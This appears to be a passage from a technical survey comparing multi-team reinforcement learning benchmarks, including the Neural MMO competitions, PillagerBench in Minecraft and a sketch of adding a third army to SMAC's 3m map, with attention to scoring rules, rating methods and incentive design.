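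The IJCAI tasks were exploring, foraging, acquiring equipment and defeating other players. Each was worth 4, 10 or 21 points, depending on the level reached. A team scored as soon as one member reached a level, so teammates could specialise. Chen and colleagues used this team score directly as the reward for their strongest baseline. Combat mattered much less to the score than in SMAC, because a team could earn 63 of the 84 points without attacking any other team. The top level of the combat task required defeating six players, so all 16 teams could in principle earn full marks by defeating 96 of the 128 agents between them.

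The NeurIPS rules made the teams' results depend more on one another. The team that survived longest got 10 points, the next seven got 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and the last eight got nothing. Each final blow against another team's agent added half a point. A team that came second in survival but landed nine final blows therefore scored 10.5, which beat the 10 points of a team that survived longest but landed none.

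Rewarding kills matters more with 16 teams than with two. In a two-team game, any damage to one team helps the other. A team that kills a rival's agent in a 16-team game takes all the risk, but the 14 uninvolved teams also benefit from the weaker rival. Without the half point for a kill, a team could do well by leaving the fighting to others. The NeurIPS competition also had a damaging fog that closed in from step 240, so teams couldn't keep their distance forever.

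Both competitions began with matches against 15 built-in teams. If all 16 teams were equal, each would win about 6% of matches, so a win rate that would be poor in SMAC can be excellent in these games. Liu and colleagues required entrants to win 40% of their matches against scripted teams to advance. In that first stage, 22 participants won all ten of their test matches, but only three did so against the trained teams of the second stage. In the IJCAI competition, 21 participants did so in the first stage and nine in the second.

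Entries then played against random groups of opponents, because there were too many possible groups to test them all. The 48 teams that passed the IJCAI qualifier could form 1,128 pairs but about 2.3 trillion groups of 16. Each final entry played about 1,000 matches. The organisers rated the entries with TrueSkill, which uses the finishing order of the whole match, so a team that came second every time would have a win rate of zero but a high rating.

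Like Elo, TrueSkill can't represent cycles, and Chen and colleagues warn that matches among many teams allow a vast range of them. A team's results can also depend on its opponents' styles. Liu and colleagues observed that most entrants in the NeurIPS competition avoided fights to secure the 10 survival points, which let the winner realikun's aggressive team grow stronger than theirs before the final battles. If so, realikun might have led by less against bolder rivals. But realikun also came first against the built-in teams, some of which were hostile, so its rivals' caution can't fully explain its win.

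Choe and colleagues tested whether one policy could learn several of these games at once. After the same amount of practice on a given game, the general policy did at least as well as a policy trained only on that game. For the competitive games, they measured this by Elo rating, using a pool that held only saved versions of the project's own policies. Agents also changed their formation to suit the rules, spreading out from teammates when they had to find food and staying close together in Sandwich, where they didn't have to find any.

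### PillagerBench: room for more teams, but two in practice

*PillagerBench* (Schipper, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests language-model agents in the building game Minecraft. Its interface accepts any number of teams of any size, but both supplied scenarios are two-minute matches between two teams of two. In Mushroom War, teams harvest mushrooms and can destroy the other team's. In Dash & Dine, they grow ingredients and cook meals for points, and can interfere with each other's crops.

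Each team's result is its own points minus its opponent's, so the game is zero-sum. Adding a third team would require a new formula. Subtracting the average of the other two scores keeps the total at zero, but a team with 10 points against rivals with 12 and 2 would get +3 despite losing. Subtracting the best rival's score gives that team −2, which reflects the loss, but the three results no longer add up to zero. Averaging would also make sabotage less valuable. With two teams, destroying a mushroom worth one point is as good as harvesting one. Under averaging, destroying it would be worth only half a point, and the third team would also gain half a point without doing anything.

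Even with one opponent, teams specialised too narrowly. Schipper and colleagues had their system, TactiCrafter, play 20 episodes in a row against a copy of itself, keeping notes on tactics and its opponent between episodes. They tested it at intervals against the scripted opponents. Its average margin against them in Mushroom War improved from −8 points to −1.8 after 15 episodes, but in Dash & Dine it fell from +3 to −5.2 after 20. The researchers attribute the difference to how much the opponent's choices matter in each game. Each test covered only about 15 episodes per scenario, so the size of the changes is uncertain.

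A separate experiment supports the explanation that teams overfit to familiar opponents. After five episodes against one scripted opponent, TactiCrafter won 60% of Dash & Dine episodes against that opponent and 44% against another. In Mushroom War, it won 33% against each, although its margin was about four points better against the familiar opponent. A team that trained with two rivals could also overfit by relying on those two to fight each other.

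### Adding a third army to 3m

Choe and colleagues list SMAC and SMACv2 among the environments that allow only two teams. This limit affects the whole design, as SMAC's smallest map shows.

| Part of the interface | SMAC's 3m | With a third team of three marines |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 30 numbers, with slots for 2 teammates and 3 enemies | 51 numbers, with 6 enemy slots and a team label for each |
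| Actions | 9, including 3 attacks | 12, including 6 attacks |
| State for central training | Two armies | Three armies, with team labels |
| Damage reward | Any fall in the enemies' total health | Only damage that the team itself caused |
| End of the battle | One army is dead or time runs out | One army is left or time runs out |
| Result | Win or defeat | Finishing order, with a rule for ties |

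The order of the enemy slots alone could decide which team loses. In SMAC, a policy that always attacks the lowest-numbered enemy within reach can do well. If teams B and C both used that policy, and A's marines came first in both of their enemy lists, they would attack A together in every battle. Shuffling the order of the rival teams before each battle would prevent this. GoBigger avoids fixed slots by giving each player a variable-length list of visible balls.

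SMAC's reward would also give a team points for damage done by others. Suppose B and C fight until one marine is left between them, while A stands aside. A's enemies have lost at least five marines' worth of health, so A collects at least 275 of a possible 530 raw points. It then has three marines against one. Correcting the damage reward would remove the unearned points but not the advantage of waiting, because the last surviving team would still win. If all three teams learned to wait, every battle would end in a timeout. A race to score points, a shrinking map or a central tile to hold would give them a reason to meet.

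Equal starting positions are also harder to arrange. Two teams can start opposite each other, with mirrored views. Three teams would have to start 120 degrees apart, but SMAC's agents move only north, south, east and west, and a 120-degree rotation doesn't map those directions onto one another. Four teams would be easier, because a 90-degree rotation maps each direction onto the next.

Testing teams in groups of three would take longer than testing them in pairs, even with few entrants. The nine teams in MARL-BattleGrounds' first tournament formed 36 pairs, each with two possible starting arrangements. They would form 84 groups of three, each with six arrangements, so playing the same number of games per arrangement would take 50,400 games instead of 7,200. Software can also be an obstacle. Suárez, Isola and colleagues (2023) built support for team objectives into *Neural MMO 2.0* but postponed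 team tasks in their competition because of the limits of existing learning libraries.

Scripting both rival armies would be easier. The learning team would then face a Dec-POMDP, as in SMAC, and researchers could keep using SMAC's algorithms and win rates. But the scripts' targeting rules would determine how often both armies attacked the learners at once, so changing either script could raise or lower every learning team's score.
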